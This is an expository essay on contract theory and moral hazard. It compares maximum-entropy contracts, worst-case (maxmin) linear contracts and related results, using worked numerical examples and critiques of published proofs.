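# Designing Payments and Rewards When Outcome Distributions Are Only Partly Known

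## What must a principal know to choose a payment scheme?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work she cannot watch. For example, a company cannot see how hard a salesperson tries, and an insurer cannot see where a customer parks his car. The principal does see results, so she ties pay to them, but they are a noisy sign of what the agent did because he may succeed by luck or fail after real effort. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and contract theory studies which payment rule deals with it best. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their contributions to contract theory.

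The same structure also appears outside the workplace. *Robust Incentives for Effort* (Carroll, 2013) lists bank lending, monopoly regulation and politicians' incentives as examples. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) adds AI services. A brand that uses an AI agent to write its marketing now usually pays by subscription or by the token (the unit of text in which providers bill), but it could pay based on audience engagement or profit instead.

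In textbook theory, the principal knows how probable every result is under each action the agent might take, and chooses the best payment rule on that basis. Real principals seldom know that much. A firm may know roughly what a sales campaign brings in on average but have almost no idea how returns are distributed around that average. Two lines of work address this problem, starting from the same model. One assumes the maximum-entropy distribution, which is roughly the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. The other looks for the payment rule with the best worst case.

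### The hidden-action model

The principal first offers a contract that sets the payment for each outcome she can observe. The agent then picks an action, which the principal does not see. The action determines the probability of each outcome. Once an outcome occurs, the principal receives its value in money and pays the agent what the contract specifies.

Only two facts about an action matter here, its cost to the agent and its outcome distribution (the probability of each outcome if he takes it). *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) defines an action as this pair. The agent takes the action that gives him the highest expected payment minus cost. The principal's expected profit is the expected outcome minus the expected payment, given the action he takes. She cannot order him to take the action she wants, so she has to find payments that make him prefer it.

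The problem depends on the agent's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral agent cares only about average pay, so he values a coin toss that pays 10 or nothing the same as a certain 5. A risk-averse agent prefers the certain 5 and will accept risky pay instead only if it averages more than 5.

Limited liability means that the agent never pays the principal; every payment is zero or more. Much of the theory depends on this assumption. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) describes what happens without it when the agent is risk-neutral. The principal sells him the whole project at a price just below the largest surplus (expected outcome minus cost) that he can generate. He then keeps every gain from his effort, so he chooses the action with the largest surplus, and the price gives her nearly all of that surplus in advance. In practice, agents such as salespeople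 do not buy the company from its owner. Risk aversion also makes the sale less profitable for the principal, because a risk-averse agent would demand a discount for carrying all the risk. This is why *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979), on which much of this literature builds, assumes a risk-averse agent.

Two assumptions complete the model. The agent always has some action that costs him nothing, so under limited liability he never has a reason to refuse the contract. When two actions leave him equally well off, he takes the one the principal prefers. This second assumption helps her less than it seems to, because she could break the tie herself by adding a cent to the right payment.

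### Why pay follows the likelihood ratio

Suppose the agent can choose low or high effort, and the principal wants high effort and knows the outcome distribution under each. Which outcomes should she pay for?

Most people would put it on the good outcomes. The theory puts it on the outcomes that are much more probable under high effort than under low. The likelihood ratio of an outcome is its probability under high effort divided by its probability under low effort, and for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability a short argument shows why it decides the matter. Let the principal raise the payment at one outcome until her expected bill under high effort has gone up by 1. Low effort now earns the agent more too, by 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the likelihood ratio of that outcome. So his reason to prefer high effort has grown by 1 − 1/ℓ. Her extra bill is the same whichever outcome she picks, and the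 outcome with the highest ratio gives her the most incentive for it. She therefore puts the whole payment there and pays nothing anywhere else, a rule that Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, also gives for this case. If high effort costs the agent c and low effort costs him nothing, her expected payment is

c / (1 − 1/ℓ*),

where ℓ* is the highest likelihood ratio of any outcome. Whatever she pays above c is the price of not seeing the action.

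A risk-averse agent would want compensation for having his whole income hang on one outcome, so the principal spreads the payments out. The ratio still governs them. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the condition for two actions and a risk-neutral principal:

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)].

Here s(x) is the payment at outcome x, and u′ is the agent's marginal utility of money, which falls as he gets richer, so the left side rises with pay. The terms f_L(x) and f_H(x) are the probabilities (or densities) of x under low and high effort, and f_L(x)/f_H(x) is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. The solution determines the positive constants λ and μ. If μ were zero, the agent would get a fixed wage, which would protect him from risk but give him no reason to work. With μ above zero, he gets more than that wage when the likelihood ratio is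 above one and less when it is below one, and the difference grows as the ratio moves further from one.

In the model, the principal knows that the agent worked, because she designed the contract so that he would. Yet she pays him as if she were a statistician testing whether he did. Holmström calls this resemblance surprising.

Pay rises with results when higher outcomes also have higher ratios, which is often but not always the case. In Holmström's lecture, output equals effort plus luck, and luck falls into two clusters, bad times and good times. An output in the lower part of the good-times cluster is high, but it counts as evidence of slacking because a hard worker would probably have produced more in good times. A smaller output near the top of the bad-times cluster counts as evidence of work, so the agent earns more for it than for the larger output.

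With more than two actions, the principal can still compute the best contract by solving one linear program (a standard optimization problem with linear constraints) for each action she might want the agent to take and comparing the results. But the best contract can be hard to interpret. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give an example with four actions and six outcomes worth 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which the best contract pays about 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04 and 0 respectively. It pays nothing for the top outcome because only the most expensive action can produce it, and the principal does not want that action, which raises the average outcome by 0.1 but costs an extra 0.2. Because pay falls as the outcome rises from 5 to 5.2, a salesperson on such a contract could earn more by hiding or cancelling an order.

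To choose a scheme this way, the principal must know every action available to the agent, the cost of each, the full distribution of outcomes under each and, if the agent is risk-averse, his utility function. Small errors in this information matter. Holmström retells an example by the economist James Mirrlees that shows how extreme the need for information can be. Luck follows a bell curve, and the principal pays a fixed wage unless output falls below some very low cutoff, when she imposes a severe punishment. By lowering the cutoff and raising the punishment together, she can come as close as she likes to the result she would get if she could see the agent's effort. This works because extremely low outputs are overwhelmingly more probable under low effort. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, and one reason to agree with him is that the scheme depends entirely on the probabilities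 of outcomes so rare that hardly anyone would have data on them.

### The same averages, opposite schemes

A small example illustrates the dependence on the distribution and will help compare the different answers later. The outcome is 0, 5 or 10. The agent is risk-neutral, has limited liability, and chooses between two actions. "Low" costs him 0 and yields 1 on average. "High" costs him 1 and yields 5 on average. The principal knows these costs and averages but nothing else about the distributions.

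High effort is clearly worth having, since it adds 4 to the average outcome and costs 1. But the averages leave one number open for each action. Low effort may produce the outcome 5 with any probability from 0 to 0.2, high effort with any probability from 0 to 1, and in each case the average then fixes the probabilities of 0 and 10. Two of the many possibilities are these:

| Case | Outcome | Probability under low | Probability under high | Likelihood ratio | Best payment |
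|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0 |
| (a) | 5 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| (a) | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| (b) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) | 5 | 0 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| (b) | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In case (a) the outcome is always 0 or 10. The outcome 10 has the highest likelihood ratio, so the principal pays only when it occurs. A payment t gives the agent 0.5t − 1 from high effort and 0.1t from low effort, so high effort is at least as good for him once t reaches 2.5. At that payment, the expected pay is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, and the principal's expected profit is 5 − 1.25 = 3.75. The agent's expected pay exceeds his cost of effort by 0.25.

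In case (b), high effort always yields 5, while low effort usually yields 0 and occasionally 10. An outcome of 10 now means that the agent chose low effort. The principal pays 1 for an outcome of 5 and nothing for 0 or 10. The agent gets 1 − 1 = 0 from high effort and 0 from low effort, and he breaks the tie in her favour. Her profit is 4, the entire surplus, because only high effort produces an outcome of 5.

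The same costs and averages can lead to opposite schemes, and a principal who guesses wrong earns less. If she offers the scheme for (a) and the truth is (b), high effort never earns the agent anything, so he chooses low effort and collects 2.5 one time in ten. Her profit is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, less than the 1 she would earn by paying him nothing. If she offers the scheme for (b) and the truth is (a), the outcome 5 never occurs, so he again chooses low effort, and her profit is 1.

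The example also shows that limited liability increases what the principal needs to know. If payments could be negative, she could charge the agent 4 for the project and let him keep the outcome, so that he would receive −4, 1 or 6. She would get 4 for certain, and he would on average break even from high effort and lose 3 from low effort. To arrange this, she needs to know only the costs and averages, not the rest of the distributions. When payments cannot fall below zero, she cannot sell him the project this way, and the rest of the distribution matters too.

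### Where the principal's knowledge can run out

In the standing example, the principal knows the mean of each outcome distribution but not how outcomes spread around it. The mean is the first moment of a distribution; the second moment would add the variance. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen built their 2018 model, the known-means model, on this information. The principal knows every action, its cost and its mean outcome, and any distribution with the right mean may be the true one. The model needs at least three possible outcomes, since with two the mean already fixes the probabilities. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) connects this approach with work on auctions in which the seller has only partial information about how much bidders value the goods. The approach also has practical appeal, because a firm with a few years of records can usually estimate an average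 much better than the chance of an extreme result.

A principal may instead not know what the agent is able to do. In Carroll's 2015 unknown-actions model, she knows the cost and full outcome distribution of some of his actions, and she recognizes that he may have others she knows nothing about. This split between full knowledge and none is stark, but it describes a common worry, that the agent will find a way to earn the payment that nobody thought of when the contract was written. In the known-means model, the principal is also unsure what the outcomes will look like and knows only averages, but she can at least list the agent's options. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review that compares two schools of research on incentives, draws a similar distinction. It finds no contradiction between Carroll's conclusions and those of the active-systems school, because Carroll's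 principal does not know the agent's set of actions, while the principal in the other school's models knows his cost function.

The agent's beliefs also matter, because he responds to the probabilities he expects, which may differ from both the truth and what the principal expects. The standard model assumes that both parties hold the same beliefs about the distributions when they sign. Holmström makes this assumption in his lecture and for most of his 1979 paper. Suppose instead that case (b) is true, the principal knows it, and she offers 1 for the outcome 5. An agent who believes case (a) thinks that 5 never happens, so he sees no point in high effort, and her profit drops from 4 to 1 even though she had the distribution exactly right. In Carroll's model, the agent knows his own options and their consequences, and only the principal is ignorant. That is reasonable for a professional who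 has done the job for years, but much less so for someone new to the task.

### Four ways to decide without full knowledge

Whatever the principal doesn't know, she needs a criterion for ranking contracts. In the most traditional approach, which economists call Bayesian, she starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possibility, say 70 percent to case (a) and 30 percent to case (b). She then chooses the contract with the highest expected profit. This gives a clear answer if she has such probabilities, but Carroll, in a 2018 survey, doubts that people can form them for the more abstract kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about actions that nobody has thought of seems to be an example.

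The maximum-entropy criterion requires less knowledge than a prior, which assigns weights to many candidate distributions. Among the distributions that fit the known facts, the principal selects the one with the largest Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, which grows as probability spreads more evenly over the outcomes. She then designs the contract as if that distribution were the true one.

The worst-case criterion uses no probabilities for the unknown part. For each contract, the principal works out the lowest expected profit consistent with what she knows, called the contract's guarantee, and she picks the contract with the largest one. Researchers call this contract maxmin when they work with gains and minimax when they work with losses, but the criterion is the same. A common objection is that hardly anyone in business plans for the worst conceivable case. Carroll answers that hardly anyone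 has a complete prior either, and that real decisions fall somewhere between the two. He also suggests reading the guarantee as a measure of how much a contract secures from how little information, without assuming that any principal actually maximizes it. These are persuasive reasons to study the criterion, but they do not show that a principal with decent data should adopt it.

In each possible case, the regret of a contract is the profit the principal could have made with the best contract had she known the case, minus the profit she makes with the contract she chose. If case (a) is true and she has offered 1 for the outcome 5, her regret is 3.75 − 1 = 2.75. The minimax regret criterion picks the contract whose largest regret over all the cases is smallest. Some authors use a ratio instead of the difference. Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro did so in 1978, in what Carroll believes is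 the earliest contracting model of this kind. Their principal did not know how fast the agent's cost rose with effort, and the contract that guaranteed her the best ratio paid him half the output.

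## What scheme follows if both sides fill the gaps by maximum entropy?

Suppose the principal and the agent both know how effort changes the average outcome, but nothing else about the outcome distribution. They still need probabilities to calculate the likelihood ratio. In *Agency Contracts under Maximum-Entropy*, Gutiérrez and Salas-Fumás (2021) assume that both parties use the maximum-entropy distribution, then solve the ordinary contract problem. The resulting contract pays an agent with logarithmic utility a fixed sum plus a fixed share of output. Other risk-averse agents get a curved version of the same scheme.

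### Why choose the largest entropy?

The maximum entropy rule comes from statistical physics. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, starts by requiring that two people with the same information assign the same probabilities. The information must be precise enough for anyone to check whether a proposed distribution agrees with it. A known average meets this requirement, unlike a rumour that sales might be good. Jaynes picks the distribution with the largest entropy among those that agree with the information, because any other would assume something the information does not contain.

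He also gives a counting argument, which can be illustrated with the standing example, where the outcome is 0, 5 or 10 and high effort yields 5 on average. If 30 periods of high effort average exactly 5, the number of possible sequences depends on how often each outcome occurs. There is only one sequence in which every period yields 5, but there are about 155 million in which half the periods yield 0 and half yield 10. There are about 5.6 trillion in which each outcome occurs ten times, more than for any other division with the same average. This even split, with probability 1/3 on each outcome, also has the largest entropy of any distribution with that average. As the number of periods M grows, a distribution with entropy H can occur in roughly e^(M(H − H′)) times as many ways as one with a lower entropy H′. For low effort, which yields 1 on average, maximizing entropy gives the outcomes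 0, 5 and 10 probabilities of about 0.826, 0.147 and 0.026.

The count is a good guide to real frequencies only if all the sequences with the right average are about equally likely. Jaynes accepts this, writing that frequencies should match the prediction when the known facts include everything that constrains the process. He thinks the method is most useful when it fails, because a persistent failure reveals a missing constraint, and he argues that such failures in the physics of heat gave the first clues to quantum theory. But discovering a missing constraint does little to help a principal who has already signed a contract. Jaynes also warns that the method reliably predicts only quantities for which its distribution has a sharp peak. Bulk quantities in physics have one, but a salesperson's results in a single year do not.

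### From a known average to the likelihood ratio

In the model of Gutiérrez and Salas-Fumás, the agent chooses an effort level a from a continuous range. Output takes one of N non-negative values x₁, …, x_N. Effort is measured by the expected output it produces, so expected output equals a. The agent's utility is U(s) − C(a), where s is his pay and C(a) is the disutility of his effort. U is concave, so he is risk-averse, and C is convex. He accepts a contract only if his expected utility is at least R, the level he could get elsewhere. The risk-neutral principal knows C, U and R, so she is ignorant only of how outcomes are spread around their average.

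Each party maximizes −Σ p_i ln p_i subject to Σ p_i = 1 and Σ p_i x_i = a. With one multiplier for each constraint, setting the derivative with respect to p_i to zero makes ln p_i a linear function of x_i:

p_i = exp(−A − B x_i).

A makes the probabilities sum to one, so A = ln Z, where Z = Σ exp(−B x_i), and B makes the average equal a.

For continuous effort, the likelihood ratio is p_i′(a)/p_i(a), the relative change in an outcome's probability as effort rises. Differentiating ln p_i gives −dA/da − (dB/da)x_i. Neither A nor B depends on which outcome occurs, so the ratio is affine in output. Whether it rises or falls depends on the sign of dB/da, and at this point the published proof contradicts itself: it sets out to show that dA/da is negative and ends by using the opposite. A direct calculation settles the matter. Since a = −d ln Z/dB, the derivative da/dB is minus the variance of output,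 V. Therefore

dB/da = −1/V < 0 and dA/da = a/V > 0,

and the likelihood ratio is

p_i′(a)/p_i(a) = (x_i − a)/V.

An outcome above the average counts as evidence of effort, and an outcome below it counts as evidence of slacking. The strength of the evidence is proportional to the outcome's distance from the average. The slip in the proof does not affect the paper's main result, Proposition 1.

The paper also states that these probabilities fall as output rises. That is true only when B is positive, which it must be if output has no upper limit. On a finite list of outcomes, B is zero when a equals the plain average of the listed values and negative when a is higher, in which case the probabilities rise with output. In the standing example, the plain average is 5, and an effort level with an average of 7 would give the outcomes 0, 5 and 10 probabilities of about 0.15, 0.29 and 0.55. The derivation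 never uses the sign of B, so this error doesn't affect the result either.

Middling results are often the most common in a business, so probabilities that only fall or only rise look odd. Gutiérrez and Salas-Fumás reply that total output is often a sum over many projects. When the total is the number of successes among M independent projects, they use the binomial distribution, which has the largest entropy among such sums. If each project can yield any whole number of units and the parties know only its average, each project follows a geometric distribution and the total follows a negative binomial one. Both totals typically have bell-shaped distributions. For both, the likelihood ratio is again (x − a)/V, with V = a(1 − a/M) for the binomial and V = a(1 + a/M) for the negative binomial.

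### The contract for a risk-averse agent

With continuous effort, Holmström's condition for the best contract becomes

1/U′(s(x)) = λ + μ p′(a)/p(a),

with λ and μ as before. Inserting the maximum-entropy ratio and solving for the payment gives

s(x) = J(α + βx), with J(y) = (U′)⁻¹(1/y), β = μ/V and α = λ − μa/V.

The function J converts a value of 1/U′ back into an amount of money. If U(s) = ln s, then 1/U′ is s itself, and the contract is α + βx. If U(s) = 2√s, then 1/U′ is √s, and the contract is (α + βx)². More generally, if U′(s) = s^(−γ), where γ is the agent's relative risk aversion, the contract is (α + βx)^(1/γ). Pay rises more and more steeply with output when γ is below 1, in a straight line when γ = 1 (the logarithmic case), and less and less steeply when γ is above 1.

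The derivation relies on the first-order approach. An agent who can choose any effort in a range must prefer the intended level to every alternative, and each alternative adds a constraint. The first-order approach replaces these constraints with the single requirement that a slight change in effort from the intended level would not change his expected utility. This is valid if his expected utility is concave in effort, because a flat point must then be its peak. Gutiérrez and Salas-Fumás assume that U(J(·)) is concave and cite theorems by Jewitt and by Chade and Swinkels, which apply because maximum-entropy distributions belong to the exponential family. Logarithmic utility satisfies the assumption. Square-root utility only just satisfies it, since U(J(y)) is then the straight line 2y. The assumption requires γ ≥ 1/2, so it excludes agents who are closer to risk neutrality. For a fully risk-neutral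 agent with limited liability, the paper obtains a debt-like contract.

The straight line also depends on effort being continuous. With two separate effort levels, the condition contains f_L/f_H, the inverse of the likelihood ratio, which falls exponentially with output under maximum entropy. In the running example, it is about 2.48 at an outcome of 0, 0.44 at 5 and 0.08 at 10. An agent with logarithmic utility would therefore get 2.04μ more for an outcome of 5 than for 0, but only 0.36μ more for 10 than for 5, so most of the increase in pay comes from avoiding an outcome of 0.

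### Other shared facts bend the scheme

Suppose output is continuous and the parties also know the average of another function, φ(x). The maximum-entropy density is then proportional to exp(−Cx − Dφ(x)), where C and D are again multipliers. If φ does not involve effort, the likelihood ratio is a constant minus (dC/da)x minus (dD/da)φ(x). The extra fact therefore changes the shape of the contract only if effort changes D (the paper's Proposition 4). For example, knowing that the variance is a fixed σ² gives a normal distribution with D = 1/(2σ²), and the ratio is still affine, (x − a)/σ². The gamma distribution, which results from knowing the averages of both X and ln X, behaves the same way.

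Effort may also raise the variance, for instance when a harder-working manager takes on more projects. Gutiérrez and Salas-Fumás use a normal distribution with mean a and variance σ²a. Their likelihood ratio simplifies to

(x² − a²)/(2σ²a²) − 1/(2a),

a parabola whose lowest point is at zero output. Over positive outputs it rises ever more steeply, so an agent with logarithmic utility would get a convex contract, somewhat like stock options. Over negative outputs it rises as losses grow, because a huge loss is a sign of a wide spread and hence of effort. Cutting off the range of outcomes removes that perverse branch, as the paper suggests. But the usual conditions for the first-order approach require a likelihood ratio that is not convex, so the contract still needs a separate justification.

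A log-normal distribution bends the ratio the other way. It follows from knowing that ln X has mean ln a − σ²/2 and variance σ², and its ratio is

(ln x − ln a + σ²/2)/(aσ²),

which is concave. Each doubling of output then adds the same amount to the pay of an agent with logarithmic utility. Near zero output, however, the ratio falls without limit and the formula eventually gives a negative payment, for which logarithmic utility is not even defined. The paper's Proposition 5 accordingly describes the convex and the concave likelihood ratio and leaves the step to contracts conditional on the first-order approach.

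If the parties know the average absolute distance between output and its mean, maximum entropy gives a Laplace distribution. Its likelihood ratio has one constant value below a and a higher one above it, which amounts to a bonus for beating a target. Gutiérrez and Salas-Fumás cite as support for their approach that it can reproduce performance standards, options and capped bonuses. This is weak evidence, because many textbook distributions maximize entropy for some choice of known facts. Someone who picks the facts after seeing the contract can therefore justify many contracts. A real test would first establish what the parties knew when they signed, but the paper uses no data. Its conjecture that contracts become more elaborate as the parties learn more about their business is plausible.

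### The numerical example

The paper illustrates the method with an agent whose utility is 2√s − a²/2 and whose reservation utility is 1.2. When the parties know only that output X is non-negative and has mean a, its maximum-entropy distribution is exponential. When they also know the mean of ln X, it is a gamma distribution with shape parameter p, which reduces to the exponential when p = 1.

The whole problem can be solved by hand. Since √s = α + βx, the agent's expected utility is 2α + 2βa − a²/2. This is concave in a, so the first-order approach is exact here, and he chooses a = 2β. The reservation utility then fixes α at 0.6 − a²/4, and the principal's expected profit is

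a − (0.6 + a²/4)² − a²V/4, with V = a²/p.

The last term is what she pays the agent for bearing risk. Maximizing over a gives:

| Shared knowledge | p | Contract | Effort | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of X | 1 | (0.46 + 0.38x)² | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Averages of X and ln X | 1.5 | (0.43 + 0.41x)² | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Averages of X and ln X | 0.5 | (0.50 + 0.32x)² | 0.65 | 0.06 |

The first two rows agree with the published figures. The third applies the same formula to a case the paper does not consider.

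In Gutiérrez and Salas-Fumás's example, the additional information lowers entropy and raises both effort and profit. They leave open whether this holds generally, and the third row shows that it does not. For a given average, the gamma distribution with p = 0.5 also has lower entropy than the exponential, but its variance is larger, so incentives cost more and the principal settles for less effort.

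The better-informed contract also accounts for little of the rise in profit from 0.12 to 0.15, most of which comes from correcting the forecast for the old contract. If the truth is p = 1.5, the contract the principal designed from the average alone earns her 0.150, although she expected 0.122. Redesigning the contract raises her profit to 0.155.

### The answer depends on how the parties describe the outcomes

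The best-known objection to maximum entropy is that its answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, gives an example. Mr. X distinguishes outcomes 1, 2 and 3, knows nothing more, and assigns 1/3 to outcome 1. Mrs. Y cannot tell 2 from 3, so she counts two possibilities and assigns 1/2 to outcome 1. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* traces the problem to the method's implicit uniform prior and suggests starting from a different one. In Grünwald's example, giving {2, 3} twice the weight of {1} would make Mrs. Y also assign 1/3 to outcome 1. Such weights are called a reference measure. Symmetry sometimes supplies one, as with the six faces of a die.

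Sales have no faces to count. The standing example, with an average of 5, allows at least three descriptions:

| How the parties list the outcomes | Probabilities of 0, 5 and 10 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Three results: 0, 5 and 10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 16.7 |
| Four results, because the firm records two kinds of 10 | 0.37, 0.26, 0.37 | 18.5 |
| Four combinations of two projects, each worth 0 or 5 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 12.5 |

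The last row is no trick. Jaynes himself derives the binomial distribution this way, by maximizing entropy over complete sequences of successes and failures.

The contract keeps the same shape under such changes. With reference weights m_i, the probabilities become m_i exp(−A − B x_i). If the weights do not depend on effort, the likelihood ratio is still (x_i − a)/V. Only the value of V changes, but it determines how much the principal expects to pay for risk and therefore how much effort she wants.

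For continuous output, the scale of measurement matters too. Suppose the agent clears square plots of land, the output x is the area he clears, and both parties know its average. If they maximize entropy over the area, they get the exponential distribution, p = 1, which gives an effort of 0.76 and a profit of 0.12 (the first row of the earlier table). If they maximize it over the length of a side, √x, with the same known average area, they get the gamma distribution with p = 0.5, and effort is 0.65 and profit 0.06 (the third row).

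Jaynes concedes that his results for continuous quantities depend on the choice of parameter, and he proposes using the symmetries of each problem to choose it. Gutiérrez and Salas-Fumás point to relative entropy, which measures a distribution against a reference distribution. This removes the dependence on the parameter, but someone still has to choose the reference, and a salesperson and his employer may choose differently.

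Some conclusions hold under any description. Grünwald proves that a known set of averages guarantees the expected value of another quantity only if that quantity is an affine function of the ones averaged. Here the parties know the average of X. With square-root utility, the agent's utility from pay is affine in output, so his effort does not depend on the unknown part of the distribution, but the principal's expected bill does. With logarithmic utility, pay itself is affine in output, so she can predict the bill for a given effort, but his choice of effort depends on the shape of the distribution. When there are three or more possible outcomes, no incentive contract with a risk-averse agent can make both his effort and her expected bill for a given effort independent of the unknown part of the distribution, because pay and the utility of pay cannot both be affine in output.

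Even the known average involves a choice, because a firm must infer an expected value from its records of past results. People usually set the expected value equal to the average of those results. Uffink (1996) finds Jaynes's argument for doing so unsatisfactory and points out that maximum entropy gives very different probabilities under other rules.

### Shared ignorance and ambiguity

Standard theory assumes that both sides hold the same distribution. Gutiérrez and Salas-Fumás justify this by arguing that two people who know the same few facts, and who both reason by maximum entropy, will arrive at the same distribution without discussing probabilities. They call this situation shared ignorance.

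The two sides seem unlikely to arrive at the same maximum-entropy distribution often, because they usually have different information. Jaynes describes a Mr. A who knows two averages and a Mr. B who knows a third as well, and their maximum-entropy distributions generally differ. An experienced salesperson, like Mr. B, usually knows more than his employer. If he has logarithmic utility and knows that sales are more erratic than she thinks, he will value the contract less than she expects and may choose a different level of effort. The paper deals with a narrower disagreement, over how effort affects average output. If the parties only describe effort differently, they can rescale the cost function until they agree. If the agent has private knowledge of how effort affects average output, the principal can offer a menu of contracts and learn from his choice. But to design the menu, she also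 needs a distribution over what he might know.

Maximum entropy also cannot account for ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Maximum entropy assigns each colour a probability of 1/2 in both urns, so the two bets should be equally attractive.

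Gutiérrez and Salas-Fumás admit that their approach cannot explain this preference. They defend it as simple and consistent with Savage's axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. They add that models with ambiguity aversion require more shared knowledge, since the parties must agree on a whole set of candidate distributions and the principal faces incentive constraints from each. Their point about tractability is fair, but a cautious principal will still find the approach lacking, because she would sign the same contract whether thousands of records supported her distribution or she had derived it from a single average. The paper also mentions a worst-case reading of maximum entropy, but the loss in that reading comes from poor predictions and is not directly tied to her profit.

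### When one side chooses what the other knows

Whoever supplies partial information can manipulate an agent who completes it by a predictable rule. In *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities*, Giordano (2026) studies a designer who sends private messages to players and discloses only some statistics of how the messages arise. The players fill in the rest by maximum entropy or a similar rule, take the completed distribution as their belief, and choose their best response to it.

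In one example, a defendant is guilty with probability 1/3, and a judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor can send her one of two messages, but he always sends the first, so it carries no information. He truthfully discloses that he never sends the second message when the defendant is guilty, but not how often he sends it when the defendant is innocent. Maximum entropy splits the 2/3 probability of innocence evenly between the two messages, so the judge assigns 1/3 each to "guilty, first message", "innocent, first message" and "innocent, second message". When she receives the first message, she considers guilt and innocence equally likely, so she always convicts. If she knew exactly how he chose the messages, he could obtain a conviction at most two-thirds of the time.

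Adding labels strengthens the effect. With a third message that guilty defendants also never receive, by the same reasoning, the probability of guilt after the first message would be 0.6. The rules Giordano studies all treat labels symmetrically. He notes that every one of them is sensitive to splitting a message into equivalent copies, and that the designer can use the number of copies as a tool. His players take the disclosed statistics at face value and do not ask why the designer withheld the rest, though a wary employee might well ask.

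His paper is about games and persuasion, not pay, but an employer often decides how to report past results to the people she pays. In the running example, recording two kinds of top result instead of one raises the maximum-entropy probability of an outcome of 10 under high effort from 0.33 to 0.37. A bonus for that outcome therefore looks more generous to the agent, even though the sales themselves haven't changed.

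## What scheme has the best worst case when only average outcomes are known?

A principal who ranks contracts by their worst-case guarantees doesn't need to make assumptions about the unknown part of the distribution. In the known-means model, where she knows the cost and average outcome of every action, Dütting and colleagues proved that some linear contract has the largest guarantee of all limited-liability contracts, including those that pay less for better results. The theorem holds for any costs and averages.

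The proof starts from the fact that a linear contract earns the same average profit under every distribution that fits the known averages. If the agent gets a share α of the outcome, an action with average outcome R and cost c is worth αR − c to him. He picks the action with the highest value, and the principal keeps (1 − α)R on average. Neither amount depends on how outcomes spread around R, so the contract's worst-case profit is the same as its profit under any of these distributions.

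### A proof with two outcomes

To show that some linear contract is at least as good as a given contract t, it is therefore enough to find one distribution under which t earns no more than the linear contract does. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* gives a short argument for doing so. Let the possible outcomes run from 0 to some maximum x_max, and suppose that every action produces only these two extremes. An action with average R must then produce x_max with probability R/x_max, and the agent's expected payment is

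t(0) + [t(x_max) − t(0)] R/x_max.

This is the height at R of the straight line through the payments for the worst and best outcomes. The payments that t specifies for the outcomes in between are never made.

If this line has slope β ≥ 0, the agent acts as if he had the affine contract t(0) + βx. He receives t(0) whichever action he takes, so it doesn't affect his choice. By offering βx instead, the principal gets the same action and saves t(0), so t earns no more than βx under the two-point distribution. Since βx earns the same profit under every compatible distribution, its guarantee is at least as large as that of t.

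If the line slopes downward, expected pay falls as the average outcome rises. The agent takes a costly action only if it pays more than his free action, so any costly action he takes must have a lower average outcome than the free one. The principal does at least as well by paying nothing, which is a linear contract with a share of zero.

The original proof by Dütting and colleagues is longer. They pick an outcome whose payment lies off the line and build distributions in which some actions produce that outcome and others don't. Both proofs assume that 0 is a possible outcome. If the worst outcome is x_min above 0, the best contract pays a share of the excess over x_min, α(x − x_min).

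### The least favourable distribution

The short proof uses the same two-point distribution for every contract, so under that distribution no contract can earn more than the best linear contract guarantees. Under any other distribution that fits the averages, the principal can earn at least that much by offering the linear contract. The two-point distribution is therefore the least favourable of these, meaning that it leaves a fully informed principal with the least profit.

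A distribution with only the extreme outcomes does harm because the outcome reveals little about the agent's action. In case (b) of the standing example, the middle outcome revealed high effort, but under this distribution it never occurs. Case (a) has exactly this distribution, and there the best linear contract, a 25 percent share, earns as much as the best contract of any kind.

A bonus of 2.5 for the top outcome alone does equally well in case (a), but its profit falls sharply in case (b). Any payment that departs from the straight line carries a similar risk. If a middle outcome pays less than the line, high effort may produce mostly that outcome, and the agent loses his reason to work. If it pays more, the agent may be able to produce it often with little effort, or high effort may produce it often and raise what the principal pays.

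The theorem is more relevant when all-or-nothing outcomes are realistic, as they are for a lawsuit or a speculative research project. A salesperson's annual sales, however, are hardly ever zero or the largest conceivable figure. A principal who knows this can rule out the two-point distribution, and the proof then no longer applies.

A risk-neutral agent with a linear contract needs to know only the costs and average outcomes of his actions to choose between them. Dütting and colleagues assume that he also knows the true distributions, and that the principal knows he does, but he would behave the same way if he knew no more than she did.

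### Several tasks

Many jobs have more than one measurable result. An employer may want to pay a salesperson both for winning new customers and for keeping old ones. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* extends the theorem to such jobs. The agent chooses a vector a of effort levels, one for each of d tasks, at a strictly convex cost c(a). The principal sees a vector of results x and knows only that its average is a. Some linear contract, which now pays a separate rate for each result, again has the largest guarantee.

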